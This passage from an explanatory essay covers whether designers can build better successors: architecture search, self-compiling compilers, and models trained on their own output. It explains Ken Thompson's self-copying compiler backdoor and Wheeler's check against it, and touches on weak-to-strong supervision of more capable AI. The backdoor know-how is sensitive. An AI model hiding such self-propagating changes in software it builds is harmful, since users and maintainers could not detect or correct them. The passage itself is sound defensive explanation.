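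Picking the best of a few random designs might have worked as well as architecture search. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) estimates that one weight-sharing search takes about as much computation as testing 15 to 30 random designs. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the random designs had a standard deviation of 0.18 points. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the best of 20 random designs would be about 0.34 points above the random average, which ENAS and NAO beat by 0.28 and 0.38 points. Some of the spread comes from luck in training, so the real benefit of choosing among 20 would be smaller.

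Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the checker, which scored designs using shared weights. They used NASBench-101, a benchmark that lists the accuracy of 423,624 designs after separate training. When they ranked designs by their accuracy with shared weights, only about 60% of pairs came out in the right order. For recurrent cells it was about 50%, no better than guessing. The best design from ten ENAS searches had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random designs. When ENAS learned from the listed accuracies instead, the chance rose to 90%, so the search method worked when its scores were accurate. This fits a pattern that Chen and colleagues noticed across research on self-improvement, where gains are larger when the checker is more reliable.

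### Training tricks and narrow search spaces

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared the designs found by eight search methods with designs sampled at random from each method's own search space, using five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. The largest improvement over random designs on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

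They then trained eight random designs with several methods. The most elaborate method, which used more filters, longer training and tricks such as cutout, raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points over the simplest. One random design reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result. Comparing a new searched network with an older human design can therefore be misleading if the new network was also trained with a newer method.

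The search space that DARTS uses left little for a search to improve. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from it, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. They also built a deliberately poor set of operations, and random designs made from it scored only 0.18 points lower. They concluded that the quality came mainly from the cell structure, which people had designed. The ranking of designs was also partly luck, since retraining with different random numbers reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs.

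Search can contribute more where good designs are rarer. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), a random search that trained 2,000 designs from NASBench-101 averaged 93.66% accuracy, while the best possible choice would have given 94.18%. The controlled experiments behind NASNet and AmoebaNet also favored learning over random search. With the same number of trials, the NASNet controller found a network that scored more than a percentage point higher after brief training than the one random search found.

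*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, helps reconcile these results. With k trials, random search will on average find a design in the top 100/k percent of the space. If every design in the top tenth is nearly as good as the best, ten trials are enough, and a cleverer method can improve on the result very little. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) adds that random search also does well because performance usually depends on only a few of the available choices.

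### Starting from basic mathematics

One way to test how much of the success of neural architecture search came from the search spaces people designed is to remove that design. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete learning algorithms, written as short programs. The programs could use 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out layers, derivatives and every other concept from machine learning. Each program has three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn can change the memory after receiving the correct answer.

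Every program starts out empty. Evolution works much as it did for AmoebaNet, except that each change inserts, removes or alters instructions. Even for a trivial task, as few as one program in 10¹² may be good. At the top of the range the researchers describe, a search tests 10,000 programs a second on each of 1,000 processor cores for five days, or about 4 × 10¹² programs in total. Random search on that scale would find about four solutions to the trivial task and would probably find none to a much harder one. Evolution gets further because a program that works slightly better than the rest becomes the starting point for the next change.

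Evolution started from empty programs and arrived at two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight affects the error. It then found programs that beat such networks at telling apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images. When training data was scarce, it found something like dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to discourage memorization. The researchers could recognize these techniques because the programs are readable, unlike most learned optimizers, which are neural networks or sets of numbers.

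Researchers could recognize the techniques AutoML-Zero found because people had already invented them. People also supplied the three-function structure, the memory for vectors and matrices, the procedure that feeds in the examples, and the tasks. The programs competed with simple networks, not with the best image classifiers of 2020. AutoML-Zero is good evidence that search can replace a great deal of human design, but the algorithms it found were well behind what human designers had achieved.

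### Why the search does not feed on its own results

The controller cannot classify images itself, so architecture search is mostly evidence about whether a successor can do well at a task its designer never performed. The evidence suggests it can. Designs found on CIFAR-10 also did well on ImageNet and in object detection, and a cell found using English word prediction did well in translation, though the searches used none of these other tasks.

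Training improves the controller's proposals during a search, but the procedure that trains it stays the same, and the networks it designs don't help design other networks. Zoph and Le came close to an exception, because their controller was a recurrent network built from LSTM cells, and their search found a cell that beat the LSTM at modeling language. A later controller could have used that cell, but Zoph and colleagues used an LSTM again when they built the controller for NASNet.

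### Searches run by language models

A language model can propose any architecture it can write as code, so nobody has to list the permitted operations in advance. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes algorithms in much the same way. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, which proposes architectures, tests them, analyzes the results and uses the analysis in its next proposals.

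ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. However, the summary may lose details that the model needs later.

In 1,773 experiments, ASI-Arch found 105 architectures that Xu and colleagues describe as state of the art. The best one improved on DeltaNet, a human design, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, another human design, had. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet as 0.34 points, so the best architecture's gain was only about one point. Picking the best of 1,773 noisy scores probably inflates even that gain.

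ASI-Evolve applies a similar process to architectures, training data and training algorithms. For its architecture search, the researchers first gave it about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs. The system checks that a design cannot see the tokens it is supposed to predict, because a model that could would score very well but be useless. The researchers then tested five of its designs at a larger scale, and the best again improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did.

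These systems have a much wider search space than NASNet's controller, but the language model that does the designing starts with far more human knowledge. It learned from published research during training, and the notes add to that. Random sampling can no longer measure what people contributed, because random code seldom runs. A more informative test would be to remove the notes, or swap in a weaker language model, and measure how much of the gain remains.

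*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) separates the contribution of a language model from that of a conventional search. The language model first writes a complete design, using at most 160 trials. Parts of that design then become slots, each with a list of alternatives, and the search fills them using at most 160 more trials. The paper reports one score for the language model's design and another for the best different design the search finds, so readers can tell whether the search improved on the original. The test tasks include predicting the results of chess games from positions and identifying who wrote a text, for which a standard image network is a less obvious starting point.

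Human knowledge also reduces the number of trials a search needs. Zoph and Le's controller started with no knowledge of networks and tried 12,800. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, share a budget of 80 research iterations. After each agent has had one turn, a rule similar to AlphaZero's search formula chooses who goes next, balancing agents whose ideas have scored well against those that have had few turns. Designs that need more computing train on less text, so a design cannot win just by using more computing.

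In wider search spaces, more of the gains come from the search itself, but people still contribute much of the success. In the narrow spaces of 2017 to 2019, people had made most of the design choices before the search began, and the search often added only a fraction of a point. AutoML-Zero left most of the design to the search, which mainly rediscovered known techniques. Searches by language models now produce designs that compete with recent human ones, in large part because the models have learned from human research.

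Unlike the earlier controllers, language models also do the same kind of task as the networks they design. A better form of attention could go into the next language model, which could then search for another improvement. The successors in these searches are still small, however. The GPT-6 Astra agents tested their ideas on models with about 150 million weights, and the researchers enlarged the best design to 1.3 billion, which is still far less capable than GPT-6 Astra. A design that performs best at 150 million weights may lose its advantage in a much larger model, and training thousands of candidates at full size would cost too much.

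## Why a compiler that compiles itself soon stops improving

Language models that search for better architectures test their designs on networks far smaller than themselves. A compiler can produce a full-size successor, because it can translate its own source code into machine instructions as it would any other program's. Each new compiler can immediately compile the source again, but if nobody changes the source, the third build is normally identical to the second.

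### How a compiler comes to compile itself

A compiler written in its own language needs something else to translate or execute it before it can compile anything. One solution is an interpreter, a program that runs source code without translating it first. Around 1961, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin used one with a compiler for the programming language LISP. The interpreter ran the compiler's source code with that same code as input and produced a compiler in machine code. In *The First Lisp Compiler*, Olsen quotes their statement that no compiler had compiled itself this way before, but adds that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might also have a claim to being first.

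Compiled LISP ran about 40 times as fast as interpreted LISP, so a compilation that had taken 40 minutes would now take one. That gain came only once because the machine-code compiler follows the same procedure as the interpreted one. Compiling its source again should therefore give the same machine code.

The other solution is to start from an existing compiler. *The magic mix* describes how to extend a language C to a larger language CC. Programmers write the CC compiler in plain C, and the C compiler translates it. Every C program is also a CC program, so the new compiler can compile its own source.

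GCC, a free compiler for C and other languages, builds itself three times by default. The computer's existing compiler makes the first build, the first build makes the second, and the second makes the third. According to GCC's developer documentation, the last two should in theory match. A mismatch normally means that the second build translated GCC's source incorrectly, according to the installation guide.

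### A 20% gain that happens once

Suppose a programmer adds an optimization to a compiler's source that cuts the running time of any program by 20%, and that applying it takes almost no time. The builds then take these times on the same job:

| Build | Made by | Time on the job |
|---|---|---|
| First | Old compiler, without the optimization | 100 seconds |
| Second | First build | 80 seconds |
| Third | Second build | 80 seconds |

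The old compiler could not apply the optimization to the first build, but the first build can apply it to other programs. The second build is therefore faster. Each build translates the same source from the beginning and applies the optimization once, so the third is no faster than the second. The third would take 64 seconds and the fourth about 51 only if each build sped up the machine code of the last.

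In a swap test, each compiler builds a successor from the same new source. The old compiler's successor runs in 100 seconds and the first build's runs in 80, so the first build is the better designer. The second build is no better a designer than the first, because it produces the same successor, though it takes less time to do so.

### Deriving the fixed point

Let s be the new source code, F(p) the machine code that a compiler following s produces for program p, and c(s, b) the output when compiler b translates s.

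1. The old compiler b translates correctly, so the first build m₀ = c(s, b) follows s.
2. The second build is therefore m₁ = c(s, m₀) = F(s).
3. Since s describes a correct compiler, F(s) is a correct translation of s, so m₁ also follows s.
4. The third build is m₂ = c(s, m₁) = F(s) = m₁.

Every later build is also F(s), the fixed point. This holds however fast the compiler runs. Recompiling brings no further improvement until someone changes the source code, s. Agents that rewrite their own source code do change it, so they can in principle keep improving.

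*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) states the theorem with its assumptions and credits it to the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk. The old and new compilers must be correct, every compilation must finish, and the hardware must work. The new compiler must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) mentions versions of a Java compiler that failed this condition because their output varied with where data was stored in memory. A compiler that writes the current time into its output also fails it.

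Comparing the second and third builds tests only the features that the compiler's own source uses, so a match does not prove that the compiler is correct. For example, a compiler that mistranslates the division of negative numbers would still pass if its source never divides a negative number.

### Measuring the compiler at work

A compiler has to guess which parts of a program will run most often. Profile-guided optimization replaces these guesses with measurements. Developers first build a version of the compiler that counts how often each of its branches runs, and use it to compile some training programs. They then rebuild the compiler using the counts. This changes the fixed point, because the output now depends on the training programs as well as the source.

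The installation guide for GCC gives a speedup of about 7%, from an old experiment with version 3.3. Clang, a compiler from the LLVM project, has gained more. According to LLVM's guide, users report 20% less compile time, and Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* quotes a 22% faster toolchain for version 17.0.4.

A tool called BOLT applies measurements at a later stage. It rearranges the machine code of a finished program so that frequently used instructions sit together, which lets the processor fetch them faster. *BOLT* (2018) reports a further speedup of 7.45% for a profile-guided GCC, and 15.0% for a Clang that already had both profile-guided and link-time (whole-program) optimization. BOLT's measurements came from building GCC, while the researchers timed a build of Clang, so the gain carried over to a different job.

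A second round on the same training programs should bring little further improvement. How often each branch runs depends on what the compiler has to do, not on where its instructions are stored, so the new counts will be almost the same as the old ones. More varied training programs can help, but those gains also shrink. LLVM (2025) reported at a conference that BOLT made Clang 20 run 27% faster. Adding one of LLVM's own libraries to the training programs had brought a big improvement, but adding another collection of programs made almost no difference.

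### Searching for the best instructions

Ordinary compilers apply rules that people wrote, and those rules may not produce the best instructions for a task. In 1987 the computer scientist Alexia Massalin introduced the superoptimizer, which tries every sequence of instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that does the same job as a given piece of code.

One of its discoveries computes the sign of a number x: −1 if x is negative, 0 if it is zero and 1 if it is positive. A programmer would normally write comparisons and jumps. The superoptimizer found four instructions that use neither, relying on the carry, a bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction overflows:

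```
add  x, x     carry is 1 if x was negative, otherwise 0
subx y, y     y becomes minus the carry
negx x        carry is 0 if x was zero, otherwise 1
addx y, y     y becomes 2y plus the carry
```

For a negative number, y becomes −1 and then −2 + 1 = −1. For zero, y stays at 0, and for a positive number, y goes from 0 to 1.

This method can't handle long programs because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 6 million sequences of four, but testing every sequence of 12 at a billion per second would take more than 7,000 years.

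A superoptimizer with a time limit could avoid the fixed point for a while. Its output would depend on its speed, because a faster version could test more instruction sequences before time ran out. But searching sequences one instruction longer takes 50 times as much work, and the program would need 18 successive 20% cuts in its running time to make up for that. In the terms of the levelling-off argument, the next gain gets harder much faster than the designer gets more productive.

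DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) searched more selectively by adapting AlphaZero's method, treating each instruction as a move in a game. It found shorter routines for sorting three and five numbers. One saving came from a step that finds the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough. LLVM's C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines, and programs that use them sort slightly faster. But a faster sorting routine would not improve AlphaDev's choice of moves, even if AlphaDev's own software used it.

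Language models can work on longer programs. For *SuperCoder* (2025), Wei, Suresh and colleagues collected 8,072 programs in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. The programs averaged 130 lines, while those in earlier collections had 2 to 15 lines and no loops. They trained a small model to rewrite code that GCC had already optimized at a high setting. The rewritten programs passed the tests 95.0% of the time and ran 1.46 times as fast on average. Before this training, the model's versions passed 61.4% of the time and ran 1.10 times as fast.

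A compiler could discard the versions that fail and keep GCC's code instead. A version that passes the tests but is wrong on some other input is a harder problem, because a compiler built from such code could introduce errors into every program it translates. Wei and colleagues measured the speedups on benchmark programs, not on the software that trains or runs SuperCoder.

### A specializer applied to itself

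A specializer takes a two-input program and a value for one of the inputs, and produces a program that needs only the other input. Given a program that raises x to the power n, and the value n = 3, it can produce one that computes x × x × x. If mix(p, a) is the result of specializing program p to the input a, then running mix(p, a) on b gives the same answer as running p on a and b.

An interpreter has two inputs, a source program and the data for that program. The Futamura projections, which bear the name of the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura, apply the specializer to the interpreter and then to itself:

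- mix(interpreter, source) takes data and returns the source program's result, so it is a compiled version of the source program.
- mix(mix, interpreter) takes a source program and returns a compiled version, so it is a compiler.
- mix(mix, mix) takes an interpreter and returns a compiler, so it is a compiler generator.

Each step gives a more general tool, but the progression stops at the compiler generator, G. By the definition of mix, running G on any program p gives mix(mix, p), so running G on mix itself gives mix(mix, mix), which is G again. As with compilers, this assumes that the specializer is correct and deterministic and that every run finishes. A better compiler generator requires someone to write a better specializer.

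### Language models that edit the compiler

Language models can now write the source changes that change a compiler's fixed point. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 19 tasks based on improvements LLVM's developers had already made. The agents received the original requests and the code from before each change.

One request concerned programs that shift the binary digits of 4 to the right by x places and keep only the last digit. Since 4 is 100 in binary, the result is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler can replace the calculation with a test of whether x equals 2. The human developer's change also covered other powers of two and numbers such as 15, which is 1111 in binary and gives 1 whenever x is less than 4. One agent's change covered only powers of two, and only one of the two kinds of right shift.

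The researchers used a proof tool to check that the new code preserved each program's behavior, and a processor model to estimate its speed. None of the four language models tested matched the human developers on both measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced valid changes as often as people did, but its changes sped up substantially fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash sped up about as many programs as people did, but was somewhat less reliable. Newer models have since replaced all four.

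Search can help a model find better rules. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini models with AlphaEvolve to rewrite the LLVM compiler's rules for when to inline a function, that is, copy its code into the places that call it. Inlining saves the time a call takes but can make a program larger. LLVM separately checks that each inlining is legal, so a bad rule can make programs slow or large but not incorrect.

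When the goal was smaller programs, a search limited to 38 measurements chosen by people leveled off at a 4.27% reduction compared with LLVM's own rules. A search that could use anything in LLVM's programming interface reached a 5.23% reduction after a day and a half. Its rules took 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, though LLVM's rules serve more than one goal.

Speed was harder to improve. The test program was Clang itself, and both searches started from a rule that never inlined anything. The search with Gemini 2.5 Pro leveled off 2.4% below the speed that LLVM's rules gave, and the one with Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten LLVM's rules after about a week. But when Gemini 3 Pro started from the best rules that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, it beat LLVM's by 0.61%. The plateau therefore came from the search's starting point, not from a limit on what inlining could achieve.

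A faster Clang could shorten later searches, because each one has to compile many programs, but the effect would be tiny. Even if compiling took up all of a week-long search, a 0.61% speedup would save only about an hour. The speedup also would not change Gemini's ability to propose rules, and Chen and colleagues do not report using any of the gains to train or run Gemini.

Their work on another compiler, XLA, comes closer to such a loop. XLA prepares machine-learning models to run on Google's AI chips. The researchers had their system write rules for dividing a model's work among chips, and after a week it performed about as well as the top entries in a public contest. Better rules could make a later Gemini cheaper to train, but the contest's organizers were still integrating them into XLA.

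### A fault that is not in the source

The derivation of the fixed point assumed that the old compiler was correct. If it isn't, the same source can lead to a different fixed point. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives a harmless example of a compiler passing on information that its source doesn't contain. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source can define \n as \n, because the compiler that translates this source already contains the character's number. To add \v, for a vertical tab, a programmer has to write the number 11 in the source once. After one build, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler contains the number and each compiler passes it to the next.

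Thompson used the same method to hide an attack. He added code to the compiler to recognize Unix's login program and make it accept a password he knew. He then added code to recognize the compiler's own source and insert both changes into the output. After compiling this version once, he could remove both changes from the source, because the new compiler would insert them into its output every time it compiled the clean source.

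The clean source now has two fixed points, one with the attack and one without it, and the starting compiler determines which appears. Comparing the second and third builds does not reveal the attack because both contain it, and further rounds do not help. Accidental faults are often easier to remove because they do not copy themselves. If the existing compiler mistranslates the first build, GCC's guide suggests that a fourth build may solve the problem.

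Wheeler writes that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs and that the group never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes that draws on forum comments, says instead that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that account is right, a bug in the hidden code kept the compiler from reaching a fixed point, and comparing successive builds would have exposed it.

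Wheeler's check uses a second, independent compiler. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its supposed source and T is the independent compiler.

1. A compiles s. The output should be identical to A, which confirms that the process is repeatable.
2. T compiles s. The output will usually contain different instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as s describes.
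3. The compiler from step 2 compiles s. The output should be identical to A, bit for bit.

This is the fixed-point theorem with a different starting compiler. Steps 2 and 3 do not use A, so a hidden change in A cannot affect them. T can be slow and can even contain hidden code, as long as that code does not affect the compilation of s in the same way. Wheeler proved that the method works under these conditions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

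Compilers thus share a limit with self-play, since a successor can inherit a fault from its designer without getting any way to find it. KataGo's games against itself did not reveal the ring attack, and it took an opponent trained to find such weaknesses to expose it. Thompson's change likewise stays hidden when a corrupted compiler builds itself, and exposing it took a compiler with a different history.

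A match in Wheeler's check shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source. The source may still contain mistakes or an attack, which people have to find by reading it. They have to read every version, because an attacker could add a self-copying change to the source of one release and delete it from the next, and someone who read only the latest source would miss it.

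## Whether a model's own output can train a stronger model

A language model that learned to imitate its own output perfectly would not change. Training on generated data can therefore help only if something makes the successor differ from its designer in a useful way. Researchers have produced such differences by averaging out the designer's errors, discarding outputs that fail a check, training a more capable learner on the designer's answers, and letting models set their own problems.

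### Averaging out errors

Weak chess players make different mistakes, so a good move that many of them find can still be the most common one in a position. A model trained on all their games can play that move every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* using games from the website Lichess. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next character in written game records, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. Each model learned only from games by players up to a chosen rating.

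A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one.

Suppose every position has ten legal moves, one of which is best, and five players contributed equally to the data. Each player knows the best move in a different fifth of all positions and plays at random in the others, so any one player finds the best move 28% of the time. In every position, a model that imitates the mixture gives the best move a probability of 28% and each other move 8%. At a temperature of 1, the model plays no better than any one player, but near 0 it almost always finds the best move.

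The real models behaved similarly. Near a temperature of 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500 (in Glicko-2 ratings, which are similar to Elo). Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. Much of the improvement came from avoiding a few serious blunders.

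A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than those players. Its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. Averaging can't remove a mistake that most players share. The researchers claim only that the models removed errors, not that they found moves no expert could. Training a new model on such a model's games should add little, because a model that always plays the same move in a given position gives its successor no differing moves to average.

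In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained an image-recognition network, the teacher, on labeled photographs and used it to label 300 million more. A student network of equal or larger size learned from both sets, then became the teacher for the next round. During training, the researchers distorted the student's images and switched off random parts of the student, so it had to match the teacher's answers under harder conditions. After several rounds, the final network classified 88.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.9% for AmoebaNet-A. The method still relied on real photographs and on human labels for the original set.

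### Keeping only the outputs that pass a check

A checker can reject errors that averaging would preserve. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, used this kind of check on written reasoning. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, the researchers keep the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on them before the next round. When the model failed a problem, the researchers also showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there.

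Checking a model's output against known answers adds outside information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit the successor. The check is crude, however, because faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still passes.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the same purpose on a much larger scale. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), the company took a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a set format, without giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. The share of problems the model solved in one try on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. People supplied the training problems and the way to check the answers, and the original model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

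Training can become unstable even with a reliable checker. A survey by Chen and colleagues describes experiments on code in which a model's success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a genuine test of each program. Methods meant to keep the model close to its earlier version did not prevent the collapse. The survey also reports that models can carry out some kinds of search but cannot learn them from written examples, so training on correct solutions does not always teach a model the method behind them.

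### A stronger learner with a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on labels from a less capable model. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and compared it with the same strong model trained on correct labels. If W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the student's and C is the accuracy with correct labels, the share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

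(S − W) / (C − W).

For example, if the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled language tasks for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. Results were much weaker for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

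A likely explanation is that GPT-4 already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. If a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes scattered mistakes, a strong model trained on those labels can recognize the distinction more easily than it can memorize the mistakes. It will still learn mistakes that follow a pattern it can recognize, which is why the extra term helps.

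The student outperforms its teacher here, but its additional ability came from its own earlier training on human text. A laboratory can repeat the process indefinitely only if it can keep making larger or better-trained students. Noisy Student also benefited in this way when its student networks were larger than their teachers.

### Problems that a program can check

All these methods need material, such as games, photographs or mathematics problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own material. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output.

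Each result gives three kinds of exercise. Suppose the program returns the second-smallest number in a list, so the input 5, 2, 9 gives the output 5. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives the output, or write the program from a description and examples of its inputs and outputs. Python checks every answer. When the model has to find an input, any list that gives 5 is correct, because the checker runs the program instead of comparing the answer with the original list.

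The same model proposes and solves the exercises, and training rewards it for both. Proposing an exercise earns no reward if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so an exercise that the model solves in one try out of ten earns 0.9. As the model improves, it solves the old exercises more often and the reward for proposing them falls, which pushes it to propose harder ones.

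The researchers started with a 7-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen2.5 that specializes in code. Its average on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although none of the exercises was a mathematics test question. More capable models benefited more, with a gain of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

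Learning to pose better exercises contributed little to the improvement. In experiments on the general-purpose version of the 7-billion-weight model, the full method raised the average by 7.0 points. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve exercises, not to propose them, the gain was still 5.6 points. The gain fell further, to 4.0 points, when they stopped showing the model its past exercises and asking for different ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on varied exercises with reliable answers.

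### Problems that only the model can check

Most questions can't be answered by running a program in a language like Python. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a language model without such a program, using two copies of the model called the challenger and the solver. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label that the next version of the solver trains to produce.

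If a share p of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched.

To measure the accuracy of the labels, Huang and colleagues compared samples of 200 questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. The results for a model with 4 billion weights were:

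| Round | Accuracy of the self-made labels | Solver's average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.58 |
| 1 | 79% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63% | 49.07 |
| 4 | – | 46.52 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth round the solver was getting worse. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round, so being larger delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

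Voting helps only when the most common answer is correct. Suppose the solver gives the wrong answer 13 six times and the correct answer 12 four times. R-Zero keeps the question, labels it 13, and trains the solver to answer 13 more often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) attributes a similar collapse in another system to rewarding agreement over correctness. In the paper's experiments, all the labels were then taken from a fixed earlier model, so errors in them couldn't feed back into later labels. Training became much more stable, and performance was about as good.

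*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of R-Zero's questions had no correct answer because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it estimated that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected that filtering by agreement among the solver's answers would remove ambiguous questions, but only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that remained after filtering were valid. The solver probably gives inconsistent answers when a question makes no sense, and that inconsistency can look like the difficulty that R-Zero rewards.

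Huang and colleagues found that a fixed version of the solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's questions and 47% of the third's. They took this as evidence that the questions got harder, but some of the fall may reflect questions that nobody could answer.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on 1,273 questions each. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model trained on the repaired questions scored 49.91 on mathematics, and the other scored 46.54. The questions had also become repetitive. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round, often worded differently enough to avoid R-Zero's penalty.

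After ten rounds, R-Zero scored 11.57 points below the model it started from. Li and colleagues' version, R-Quest, finished 5.75 points above it and scored highest in the last round. R-Quest first trains the solver to recognize invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, and it compares questions by the kind of problem they pose. That preliminary training alone added only 0.90 points, so most of the gain came during the rounds that followed. But R-Quest also mixes some of the original labeled data into every round, so a stronger model's judgments continue to guide it.

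Similar problems arise in models that work with images. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated label accuracy of a system called VisPlay fell from 72% to 61% in three rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), by contrast, a model with 8 billion weights improved on visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and to 56.6% after five. Five rounds are too few to rule out a decline, since R-Zero's larger models also declined later.

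The self-play systems described so far start with a model trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two networks from random weights. One writes programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict their output. Neither is trained on natural data, yet the second network's predictions of natural data improve steadily as the pair trains with more compute. This fits Finzi and colleagues' finding that a model can learn useful structure from the output of short programs. The result is a proof of concept and is still far from a working language model.

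### Model collapse

R-Zero loses accuracy partly because some of its labels are wrong. Model collapse can happen even without wrong labels. It is the loss of rare material when each model learns only from a sample of the previous model's output. It can happen quickly, as the example of a bell curve shows.

Draw n numbers from a bell curve with mean μ and variance V, and let x̄ be their average. The variance of a new curve fitted to these numbers is their average squared distance from x̄, which always equals

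(average squared distance from μ) − (x̄ − μ)².

The first part has an expected value of V. The second has an expected value of V/n, because the average of n independent draws has a variance of V/n. The new curve's expected variance is therefore

V − V/n = V(1 − 1/n).

The fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow because the sample points lie closer to their own mean, x̄, than to the true mean, μ. If each generation learns only from n samples from the previous one, the expected variance after t generations is V(1 − 1/n)ᵗ, where V is the original variance. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is expected to remain after 100 generations.

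A curve with 37% of the original variance is about 61% as wide as the original. If the mean has not moved, values at least three of the original standard deviations away from it now occur about once in 1.4 million draws, compared with once in 370 before. Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the average variance constant across many chains of generations. But a few chains that widen keep that average up, and the typical chain still shrinks to about 36% of the original variance.

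Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found the same loss of rare material in language models. They trained each generation of a small model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The decline was much smaller when a tenth of each generation's training data came from the original set.

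Discarding the old data in every generation is unusual in model training. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. This can avoid collapse, according to the summary of the result in *Technohybridism* (2026).

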